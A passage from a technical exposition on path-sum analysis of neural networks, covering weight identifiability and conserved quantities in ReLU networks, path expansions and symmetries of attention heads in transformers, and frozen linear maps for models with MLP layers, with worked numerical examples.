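Rescaling units or reordering them within a layer doesn't change the function, so the weights can be recovered from the function only up to these changes at best. In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) used the path vector to study when such recovery is possible. One part of the problem is to recover the path vector from the function, and the other is to recover the weights from the path vector.

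Logarithms settle the first part. If no weight is zero, then

$$\ln|\Phi|=B\,\ln|\theta| ,$$

where $B$ is the matrix of paths and weights described earlier. Its rank is $d-h$ for $d$ weights and $h$ hidden units, so the solutions for a given path vector form a family with $h$ free dimensions. Rescaling the $h$ hidden units already supplies that many. The path vector and the signs of the weights therefore fix the weights up to rescaling.

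In the one-unit network, $uv=6$ and $uw=-6$. If we know that $u$ is positive, choosing its value determines $v=6/u$ and $w=-6/u$, and different choices give rescalings of the same network. If we don't know the sign of $u$, $-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x+2)$ also has these path values. The path values also fail to determine $v$ and $w$ when $u=0$, because both path values are then zero whatever $v$ and $w$ are.

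The same matrix gives the Jacobian. Verbockhaven shows that

$$J=\mathrm{diag}(\Phi)\;B\;\mathrm{diag}(1/\theta),$$

which means that the derivative of a path value with respect to a weight on the path is the path value divided by that weight. An earlier proof of the rank, in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025), relied on a theorem about cycles in graphs. Verbockhaven's formula is also much faster than differentiating each path value separately, but the matrix still needs a row for every path. The tests used five inputs, two outputs and at most three hidden layers of eight units. Without biases, the largest such network has 184 weights and 5,120 paths. Verbockhaven acknowledges that the full computation is still practical only for toy networks. Path-SGD, path-conditioned training and the pruning score avoid the problem because they need only sums over paths.

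Recovering the path vector from the function is harder. The outputs on a fixed set of inputs are locally linear in the path vector, so enough suitable inputs can determine it. In the one-unit network, the outputs at $x=2$ and $x=3$ are 6 and 12, which give $uv=6$ and $uw=-6$. Inputs below 1 give no information because the unit is off there. Stock and Gribonval derived conditions under which a finite set of inputs identifies a deep network among all those with nearby weights. For networks with one hidden layer, they found necessary and sufficient conditions.

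Some functions do not determine their path vector at all. Two units that switch on at the same place can trade weight, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\tfrac32\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. In deeper networks, biases can shift between layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a continuous symmetry of this kind, which the following small case illustrates:

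$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+t)-1-t\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\quad\text{for every } t>-1 .$$

The first unit's kink does not appear in the output because the second unit is off there. As $t$ changes, two bias paths change value while the function stays the same. The path vector therefore removes the redundancy due to rescaling, but not every redundancy in the weights.

### What gradient flow conserves

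Rescaling also leaves a trace in training. Because it does not change the error, the derivative of the error in the direction of a rescaling is zero. For a hidden unit, this means that

$$\sum_{\text{in}}w_e\,g_e-\sum_{\text{out}}w_e\,g_e=0 ,$$

where the first sum includes the bias. Gradient flow moves each weight at the speed $-g_e$, so the expression above is $-\tfrac12$ times the rate of change of

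$$\sum_{\text{in}}w_e^2-\sum_{\text{out}}w_e^2 .$$

This difference therefore stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) credits the result for ReLU networks to a 2018 paper by Du and colleagues.

In the one-unit network, the difference is $4+4-9=-1$. In the version rescaled by 1,000, it is about 8 million, and gradient flow cannot reduce it. An initial imbalance therefore persists throughout training, and a single well-chosen rescaling beforehand can have a lasting benefit. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other.

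The conserved quantities supply the information missing from the path vector. With $uv=6$, $uw=-6$ and a difference of −1, we get $72/u^2-u^2=-1$, whose only positive solution is $u=3$. Similarly, in any network without zero weights, the path vector, the signs of the weights and one conserved number per hidden unit together determine every weight.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, asked whether gradient flow conserves any other quantities regardless of the dataset. They reduced the question to an algebraic calculation based on the Jacobian of the path vector and wrote an algorithm that counts the independent conserved quantities. For the ReLU architectures they tested, it found only the known ones. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) describes the known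 quantities, one per hidden unit, as the complete list. Part of the theory behind the calculation remained unproved for deeper ReLU networks.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every independent conserved quantity of gradient flow comes with a symmetry, but some symmetries yield no conserved quantity. This differs from physics, where Noether's theorem derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry. For example, a linear network with two 2-by-2 weight matrices has four independent symmetries and only three conserved quantities. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* proves that the shift of biases between layers is another symmetry that yields no conserved quantity.

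Actual training takes finite steps on small batches, so it conserves these quantities only approximately, as Marcotte and colleagues note. The gradient step in the table above changes the one-unit network's difference from −1 to −0.59. The error from a single step is proportional to the square of the step size, so a step a tenth as large would change the difference by 0.0041.

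## Attention heads as gates: the sum over paths in attention-only transformers

Nearly all the gates so far have been either 0 or 1. Attention in transformers multiplies signals by numbers anywhere between 0 and 1. Like ReLU gates, these numbers depend on the input, and a transformer made only of attention layers can also be written exactly as a sum over paths.

### Tokens, residual streams and heads

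A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a number called a logit for each token that could come next. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability. A transformer first uses an embedding matrix $W_E$ to turn each token into a vector, which is the initial state of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes updates from the residual streams and adds them to the streams. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts each stream into logits.

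Standard transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of most of their analysis and also ignored biases and normalization.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. A head multiplies each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results over positions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Its update at position $i$ is therefore

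$$h(x)_i=W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V\,x_j=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad W_{OV}=W_OW_V .$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each $i$. Those for later positions are zero, because the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The head computes the weights from scores,

$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K ,$$

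where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce vectors called queries and keys, and the function that turns scores into weights is the softmax. The matrix $W_{QK}$ (the QK circuit) thus determines which tokens the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ (the OV circuit) determines what it copies from them. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each head worked internally with only 64 numbers, so its OV matrix had 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64.

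### Expanding the layers into paths

People read networks with skip connections as collections of paths before transformers existed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this for image classifiers made of blocks that add their output to their input. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. When they deleted single blocks from a trained 54-block network, the error did not change noticeably, except for a modest effect from the few blocks that reduce image resolution. Deleting any layer from a network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance.

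Their expansion does not fully separate the paths, because the blocks are nonlinear. With two blocks, it contains the term $f_2(y_0+f_1(y_0))$, which does not split into one part for $y_0$ and another for $f_1(y_0)$. An attention head's output does split this way, because the head is linear in the residual streams when its attention weights are held fixed.

For a model with one attention layer, let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$, written as a vector with a single 1. Multiplying out the embedding, the layer and the unembedding gives the logits at position $i$:

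$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j .$$

The first term is the direct path, which moves no information between positions, so it can only represent how likely one token is to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The sum over $h$ has one term for each head. A head's attention weight depends on the current token and the earlier token it copies from, while its matrix product depends on the earlier token and the predicted one. Elhage and colleagues show that this split limits what a head can do. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

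With a second layer, heads can also act in sequence. The logits now contain the direct path, one term for each head in either layer, and one term for each pair of heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the first and second layers:

$$\sum_j\big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij}\;W_UW^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}W_E\,t_j .$$

The pair behaves like a single head with its own attention weights and OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

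Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already derived the formula for any number of layers. In each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. Its contribution combines a product of attention matrices, which depend on the input, with a product of fixed weight matrices. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but one can exclude the longer ones by running the model repeatedly with fixed attention weights. Biases add the same vector at every position and for every input, because averaging identical vectors does not change them, whereas in a ReLU network the paths that start at biases switch on and off depending on the input.

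A small example shows the terms separately. Suppose there are two layers with one head each, and each residual stream is a single number, initially 4 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. The OV matrices are then also single numbers, 1 in the first layer and 3 in the second. Position 1 can attend only to itself. Position 2 attends to positions 1 and 2 with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first layer, and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second.

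The first layer changes the streams at positions 1 and 2 to $4+4=8$ and $0+0.5\cdot4=2$. The second adds $3\,(0.25\cdot8+0.75\cdot2)=10.5$ at position 2, which gives 12.5. The table lists only the paths from position 1 to position 2, because position 2 starts at 0 and paths from it contribute nothing.

| Path from position 1 to position 2 | Product of attention weights | Product of OV matrices | Term |
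|---|---|---|---|
| First head only | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second head only | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Both heads, moving in the second layer | 1 · 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Both heads, moving in the first layer | 0.5 · 0.75 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Sum | | | 12.5 |

### Holding the attention patterns fixed

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the OV and QK circuits separately. They imagine running the model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with the weights fixed at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This function is the counterpart of the linear function that a ReLU network computes on one linear region. In the small example, it is $3.125\,x_1+4.875\,x_2$ at position 2.

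The frozen map does not show where the attention weights came from. A first-layer head's output can enter a second-layer head's values, queries or keys. Only its effect on the values, known as V-composition, creates a virtual head in the sum over paths. Its effects on the queries and keys, known as Q-composition and K-composition, change the second head's attention weights instead.

The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" carries a record that "Mr" came before. At the second "Mr", the induction head attends to the position with this record and raises the logit of "Dursley". In the sum over paths, that contribution runs from "Dursley" through the induction head alone.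 The first-layer head is not on the path, but without its output the induction head would not attend to the right position. As in the experiments with retrained ReLU networks, much of what the model has learned is in the computation of the gates.

### Comparing the two sums

Neither literature seems to set the two formulas side by side, but the correspondence follows directly from them.

| | ReLU network | Attention-only transformer |
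|---|---|---|
| Steps of a path | One unit per layer | One head or a skip per layer, and a position after each layer |
| Gate | 0 or 1 for each unit | Attention weight between 0 and 1 for each head and pair of positions |
| Path value | Product of weights, a number | Product of OV matrices, a matrix |
| Path activity | Product of gates | Product of attention weights |

Unlike a ReLU unit, which can be off, a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy, because its attention weights always sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads which find no match attend to the first token, where the value vector is small, so a large attention weight can have a negligible effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) recommends multiplying the transformed vector by the attention weight and measuring the length of the result, which accounts for both the gate and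 the value.

For a given sequence of heads and final position, the activities of whole paths, which are products of attention weights, also sum to 1 over all routes through the text. Each sequence of heads therefore produces a weighted average of the tokens. Repeated averaging makes positions more alike. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network with no skip connections or MLP layers, the differences between positions shrink extremely fast if its weights are small enough. When the constant in their bound is 1, each layer cubes a measure of these differences. A starting value of 0.5 becomes at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. Skip connections can prevent this, because the path that skips every layer keeps the original tokens distinct.

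### Attention weights respond to small changes

The frozen map of a ReLU network is also its gradient, because the gates have zero derivative almost everywhere. Attention weights change smoothly with the input, so the frozen map of a transformer leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from those changes.

The first head in the small example averages the values 4 and 0 with equal weights, so its output at position 2 is 2. Suppose the scores depend on some other part of the input. The derivative of the output $y$ with respect to the score of a token with value $v_j$ and attention weight $A_j$ is

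$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(v_j-y).$$

For the first token this is $0.5\,(4-2)=1$. Raising its score by 0.1 increases the output from 2 to about 2.1. The frozen map's output stays at 2 because it holds both attention weights at 0.5.

The frozen map still gives the exact gradient through the values. If the first value rises from 4 to 4.1 while the scores stay the same, the output rises by 0.05 in both the real head and the frozen map. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the general rule that, in backpropagation, the value at position $j$ receives the gradient $\sum_i A_{ij}\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the weighted average at position $i$. The rest of the gradient goes through the queries and keys, and freezing removes it.

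As a result, the gradient times the input no longer equals the output, as it does in a ReLU network without biases. Let the first token's score be an input coordinate equal to $\ln 3\approx1.1$, and the second token's score 0. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. The frozen map also gives 3. But the gradient times the input is $0.75\cdot4+0.75\,(4-3)\cdot1.1\approx3.8$.

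The gradient can be misleading when attention is concentrated. If the first token has an attention weight of 0.99, the output is 3.96 and its derivative with respect to the first score is only about 0.04. Elhage and colleagues point out that an induction head with very concentrated attention therefore has small gradients through its keys. Methods that assign credit by gradients would then give little credit to the token before the attended one, although it determined where the head attended. When attention is nearly all-or-nothing, the frozen map and the gradient agree, but neither shows what would happen if the head attended elsewhere. Deleting a unit from a ReLU network raises the same problem, since other gates may flip.

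An attention head that puts all its weight on one position resembles a max-pooling unit, except that its output can jump when the selected position changes. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest signal, so its output does not jump when two signals tie and the selection switches. The attention head selects by score but outputs a separate value, so in the example a tiny change in the scores could make the output jump from 0 to 4.

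### Normalization layers

Transformers usually normalize the residual stream each time a layer uses it. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is a fixed affine operation, so Elhage and colleagues merge these steps into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies every path through that layer by the same factor at each position, which depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Dong and colleagues include the factor in the weight matrices, which then also depend on the input.

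The frozen map must therefore hold these factors fixed as well, so it again differs from the gradient. A simple version of normalization divides a vector by its length. The vector $(3,4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Doubling it to $(6,8)$ gives $(0.6,\,0.8)$ again, but the frozen map still divides by 5 and gives $(1.2,\,1.6)$. Raising only the first coordinate of $(3,4)$ increases the first output at a rate of 0.128, compared with 0.2 under the frozen map. It also lowers the second output, because the vector's length grows, whereas the frozen map leaves the second output unchanged.

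If a function depends only on the normalized vector, scaling the original vector doesn't change its output, so the gradient times the input is zero. The frozen map still reproduces the output.

### A larger symmetry

Positive rescaling is the only continuous change to a ReLU unit's weights that always preserves the network's function. An attention head allows a larger set of changes because its value and output matrices are separated only by an average over positions, with no nonlinearity. Replacing $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$ therefore leaves the product $W_{OV}$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. Similarly, replacing $W_K$ with $MW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $M^{-\top}W_Q$ preserves $W_{QK}$.

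*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes this as the crucial difference between attention and MLPs. A set of 64 ReLU units has 64 free scaling factors, while $M$ has 4,096 free entries for a head with 64 internal coordinates. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that one can reorder the heads within a layer.

Some position encodings reduce this freedom. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that this leaves only a rotation and a positive rescaling in each two-coordinate plane, which reduces 4,096 free parameters to 64 for a head of size 64. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the freedom between values and outputs is unaffected.

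Measures computed from a head's raw weights, like those computed from a ReLU network's, can change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the function the same. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ does not change the model's outputs, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that the two sets of gradients scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change.

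For ReLU networks, path values solved this problem. If we treat a head's internal coordinates as units, they don't. Take a head with one input coordinate, one output coordinate and two internal coordinates, all of whose weights are 1. It has two paths of value 1, and its OV matrix is the single number 2. Now choose

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad MW_V=\begin{pmatrix}1\\11\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_OM^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}-9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

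The path values become −9 and 11. Their sum is still 2, but the sum of their absolute values has risen from 2 to 20, and it grows without limit as the entry in $M$ grows.

The OV matrix is the natural replacement for the separate path values. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that the attention output determines only the OV product, not its two factors. For the same reason, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the OV and QK products as the standard description of a head.

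Choosing a norm for the product requires care too. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of absolute entries doubles from 1 to 2, while the Frobenius norm stays at 1. A sum of absolute values over residual-stream coordinates is therefore as arbitrary as one over internal coordinates. Multiplying by $W_E$ and $W_U$ avoids this because the rows and columns then correspond to tokens, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each such matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

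### Composition scores and their correction

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a score for each pair of heads from different layers. For V-composition it is

$$\frac{\|W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^{h_2}_{OV}\|_F\;\|W^{h_1}_{OV}\|_F}.$$

For K-composition, $W^{h_2}_{QK}$ replaces $W^{h_2}_{OV}$, and for Q-composition its transpose does. They then subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shapes.

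When both OV matrices have rank 1, the first head writes along a single direction of the residual stream, and the second head responds to a single direction. Before the subtraction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between these directions, so it is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The formula contains only OV and QK products and Frobenius norms, so changing the basis inside a head or rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the score. But in a model without normalization, stretching the residual stream along one direction and compensating in the other matrices would change it. Dividing by the two norms removes information about size, so two heads with negligible weights can still score highly. The score also doesn't depend on attention weights or the actual contents of the residual stream, much as a path-norm counts every path as active.

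After publication, Elhage and colleagues found an error in the software behind their diagram of these scores. To save time, it reordered the matrix products. Moving the last factor of a product to the front preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

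Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms are 0 and 1. For K-composition, the intended quantity was the norm of $W_Q^\top W_K\,W_OW_V$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ come from the second head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ from the first. One of the two versions the software computed was the norm of $W_K\,W_OW_V\,W_Q^\top$.

A test of invariance would have exposed the mistake. Changing the basis of the second head's queries and keys by an invertible matrix $M$ leaves the model and the intended product unchanged. But the reordered product $N$ becomes $MNM^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues but usually a different Frobenius norm, so the software assigned different scores to identical models.

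The error moderately changed the conclusions. The original diagram showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. In the corrected diagram, that connection remains equally important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues explain that the faulty score filtered out other kinds of composition because it responded to the specific match between queries and copied information that induction requires.

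### Whether path-norms extend to attention

Gonon and colleagues exclude attention from their framework. They say their proof could extend to other activations that allow the same positive rescaling as ReLU and satisfy a contraction lemma, which generally requires a limit on how fast the activation's output can change.

Attention meets neither condition. Doubling the residual streams doubles the values but quadruples the scores, so it also changes the attention weights. The output can also change arbitrarily fast, so no constant computed from the model's weights can limit the slope for all inputs. In the two-token example, the output changed at a rate of 1 as the first score rose. With values of 4,000 and 0, the rate would be 1,000.

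A weaker statement does hold in a model without normalization. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so under any attention pattern, a path's contribution is at most the largest absolute row sum of its OV product times the largest initial coordinate. Adding these row sums over all sequences of heads gives a total that limits the whole final residual stream in the same way. In the two-layer example the total is $1+1+3+3=8$ and the largest initial coordinate is 4, so the limit is 32. The actual value was 12.5. The same total limits the slope of the frozen map, but not that of the transformer.

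Recent work on path vectors has mostly stayed with ReLU networks, as Lebeurrier and colleagues did in 2026. The closest extension is by Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, who study what gradient flow conserves in transformers. For one attention head, the products of queries with keys and of values with outputs take the place of the path vector. In the notation used here, gradient flow conserves the matrices

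$$W_QW_Q^\top-W_KW_K^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_VW_V^\top-W_O^\top W_O .$$

The diagonal entries of the second matrix have the same form as the conserved quantity of a ReLU unit, but the off-diagonal entries have no counterpart in ReLU networks. For a head of size 64, each matrix contains 2,080 independent conserved numbers, whereas 64 ReLU units have 64 in total.

Marcotte and colleagues proved that this list is complete for a single head, under mild conditions on the weights. With several heads, these quantities stay constant for each head, but it is not known whether there are others. The deep transformer they analyse has one head per layer and no normalization. When training instead uses a simplified version of Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, they found no conserved quantities in an attention layer except in a trivial case with one-by-one matrices.

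The path kernel also has an analogue in attention networks. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) analyses a simplified deep attention network and shows that the network's predictions depend on a sum of kernels, each comparing two attention paths through the heads. Learning gives more weight to the kernels that match the labels, and the paper uses these weights to decide which heads to prune.

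Existing generalization bounds for transformers work layer by layer. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) compares its own bound with two earlier ones, from 2022 and 2024. Both earlier bounds contain a norm of the weights and the factor $C^L L^{3/2}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ limits how much one layer can amplify a change. With $C=2$ and 12 layers, this factor is about 170,000. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) lists further bounds based on norms or ranks, including several that do not grow with the length of the text.

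Sakai and Imaizumi reduce the exponential factor by letting the bound adapt to the singular values of each trained matrix. At one extreme, the exponential disappears and the bound depends on rank, with a main term of about $L\sqrt{rN}/\sqrt n$ for $L$ layers and matrices of width $N$ and rank $r$. With 12 layers, a width of 768 and full rank, this term falls below 1 only after about 85 million training examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. In small versions of the language model BERT, the main factor in their bound grew more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor in the 2022 bound.

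Their analysis avoids unlimited slopes by shortening any vector longer than 1 after each step, which also limits the differences between values. It uses single-head layers without skip connections, so there is only one sequence of heads from input to output. It takes norms of the combined query-key matrix, which a change of basis inside the head does not affect. But the bound treats each layer's matrices separately, so it does not account for two consecutive heads using perpendicular directions of the residual stream, in which case the norm of the product of their OV matrices would be zero.

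## Transformers with MLP layers: freezing the gates and following paths between features

In a standard transformer, each attention layer is followed by an MLP layer. The MLP has one hidden layer, takes the residual stream at one position as input, and adds its output back to that stream. Its hidden units, usually called neurons, have gates, so the path expansion that works for attention layers alone does not work when MLP layers are included.

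### Why a layer's response to a sum does not split

If an attention layer adds $\mathrm{Att}(x)$ to the residual stream $x$, the MLP layer after it receives the sum of the two, and the stream becomes

$$x+\mathrm{Att}(x)+\mathrm{MLP}\big(x+\mathrm{Att}(x)\big).$$

Because MLP layers are not linear, the last term cannot generally be split into $\mathrm{MLP}(x)+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Att}(x))$, which would make the output a sum of four separate paths. An informal online note on transformer circuits used this split for models of any depth, but its author withdrew the mathematics after a reader pointed out the nonlinearity.

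Suppose a neuron receives $a=3$ from the token's embedding and $b=-2$ from an attention head. It outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2)=1$, but applying ReLU to each part separately would give $\mathrm{ReLU}(3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)=3$. The neuron has only one gate, which depends on the sum $a+b$.

The split is exact when the gate is fixed at its value for this input. Here $a=3$, $b=-2$ and $g=1$, so $g\,(a+b)=ga+gb=3-2=1$. If $b$ were −4, the gate would be 0 and both terms would be 0, even though $a=3$ alone would activate the neuron.

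For an MLP layer without biases, fixing the gates gives $W_{\mathrm{out}}\,D\,W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of gates, just as in a ReLU network. If we also fix the attention weights and normalization factors, every step of the transformer is linear. The logits are then a sum over paths. At each attention layer, a path goes through one head or skips the layer, and at each MLP layer, it goes through one neuron or skips the layer. The path value combines the OV matrices with the neurons' weights, and the path activity combines the attention weights with the neurons' gates.

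### Gates that are real numbers

Most language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, but these can also be written as a gate times the pre-activation. GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and Swish is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. At $z=1$, the GELU gate is 0.84 and the Swish gate is 0.73. With GELU, the neuron above therefore outputs 0.84, which splits into $0.84\cdot3=2.52$ and $0.84\cdot(-2)=-1.68$.

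A GELU neuron's gate changes whenever its input does, so a GELU network has no linear regions on which one frozen map stays valid. If $a$ rises from 3 to 4, the ReLU neuron outputs 2, as does its frozen map. The GELU neuron outputs 1.95, but its frozen map still uses the old gate and gives 1.68.

Many recent models, including Llama 3, use SwiGLU units, which multiply two functions of the input:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w\cdot x)\;(r\cdot x).$$

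In a SwiGLU unit, $\mathrm{Swish}(w\cdot x)\,(r\cdot x)$, it is not obvious which factor is the gate. Suppose $w\cdot x=x_1=2$ and $r\cdot x=x_2=3$, so the output is about 5.28. Holding the Swish factor fixed gives the linear function $1.76\,x_2$, so the whole output is attributed to $x_2$. Holding the sigmoid and $r\cdot x$ fixed gives $2.64\,x_1$, so the whole output is attributed to $x_1$. Both functions equal 5.28 at this input. A ReLU unit does not have this ambiguity, because its gate is constant around almost every input.

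### One linear map for each prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed frozen maps for complete language models. A transformer's output does not equal its gradient times its input, as that of a ReLU network without biases does, so Golden's software treats attention weights, normalization factors and smooth gates as constants when it differentiates. For SwiGLU, it holds the Swish factor constant. The result is one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, and the predicted output vector is

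$$y=\sum_i J_i\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. In path terms, $J_i$ is the sum over all paths from that token to the output, with every gate fixed. For Llama 3.2 3B, each $J_i$ has 3,072 rows and columns.

The sum matched the model's output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output. Golden tested six families of open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

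The matrices had very low rank, so a few input and output directions accounted for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden converted the main output directions into their nearest tokens, which included plausible continuations such as "most" and "one". The main input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

The small error is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the interpretation. Many matrices map a given input to the same output, because adding any matrix that sends the input to zero leaves the output unchanged. The two frozen versions of the SwiGLU unit are an example. In a ReLU network, the frozen map must also reproduce the outputs for all nearby inputs, and only one matrix does. Golden stresses that the map for a language model is accurate only at the input where it was computed, so nearby inputs can't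 be used to test it.

### Linear regions as units of analysis

Earlier work focused more on the regions themselves. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) used the exact linear function on each region to explain a classifier's predictions, and proved that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed these polytopes as basic units for interpreting networks.

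Black and colleagues saw problems with the two usual choices, single neurons and directions (weighted combinations of neurons). Single neurons often respond to unrelated things; one neuron in an image classifier responded to both dogs' noses and metal poles. Directions work better, but a direction's effect can depend on its length. When they scaled up a hidden layer's response to a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah because the scaling had switched later units on or off, which changed the set of active paths.

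They call an activation pattern over several layers a spline code, and describe it as a label for a pathway through those layers. Neighbouring polytopes differ in a single gate, so their linear functions are similar unless that gate's unit has unusually large weights. A group of similar codes might therefore correspond to a single meaning.

Black and colleagues tested this by clustering hidden activity in the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. Most clusters had one recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the codes also grouped similar examples, even though a code records only which neurons are on. But directions found by a standard method also had largely consistent meanings, which weakens the case for replacing them.

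Black and colleagues also counted boundaries between pairs of images. The trained classifier had slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically significant, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. A prediction about scaling was less well supported. Boundaries were dense when they shrank an activation vector towards zero, but the class also changed at large scales, where boundaries were sparse.

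The forum discussion of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* includes the point that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. If every polytope boundary passes through the origin, as in a ReLU network without biases, scaling a vector by a positive factor never crosses a boundary, so each direction stays in a single polytope.

The proposal's main difficulty is that a polytope is one undivided object. Black and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to break a description by polytopes into features that people can understand independently. The path sum splits the function on a region into terms, but there are far too many of them. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) has since returned to local geometry to decompose activations in language models.

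### Changing the unit from neurons to features

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. In each layer, a path can go through one head or skip attention, then go through one neuron or skip the MLP. This gives $13\cdot3{,}073$ choices per layer and about $10^{55}$ paths in total, before counting positions in the text.

Another objection to studying weight paths through single neurons would remain even with faster computers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that interpretable features are typically combinations of many neurons. A path through one neuron therefore carries a small part of many features, and the influence of one feature on another is spread over thousands of paths, each with its own gate. On this view, single-neuron paths are the wrong thing to study, even if their sum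 is exact.

Their answer was to keep the sum and change the units. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider ReLU network that has one hidden layer:

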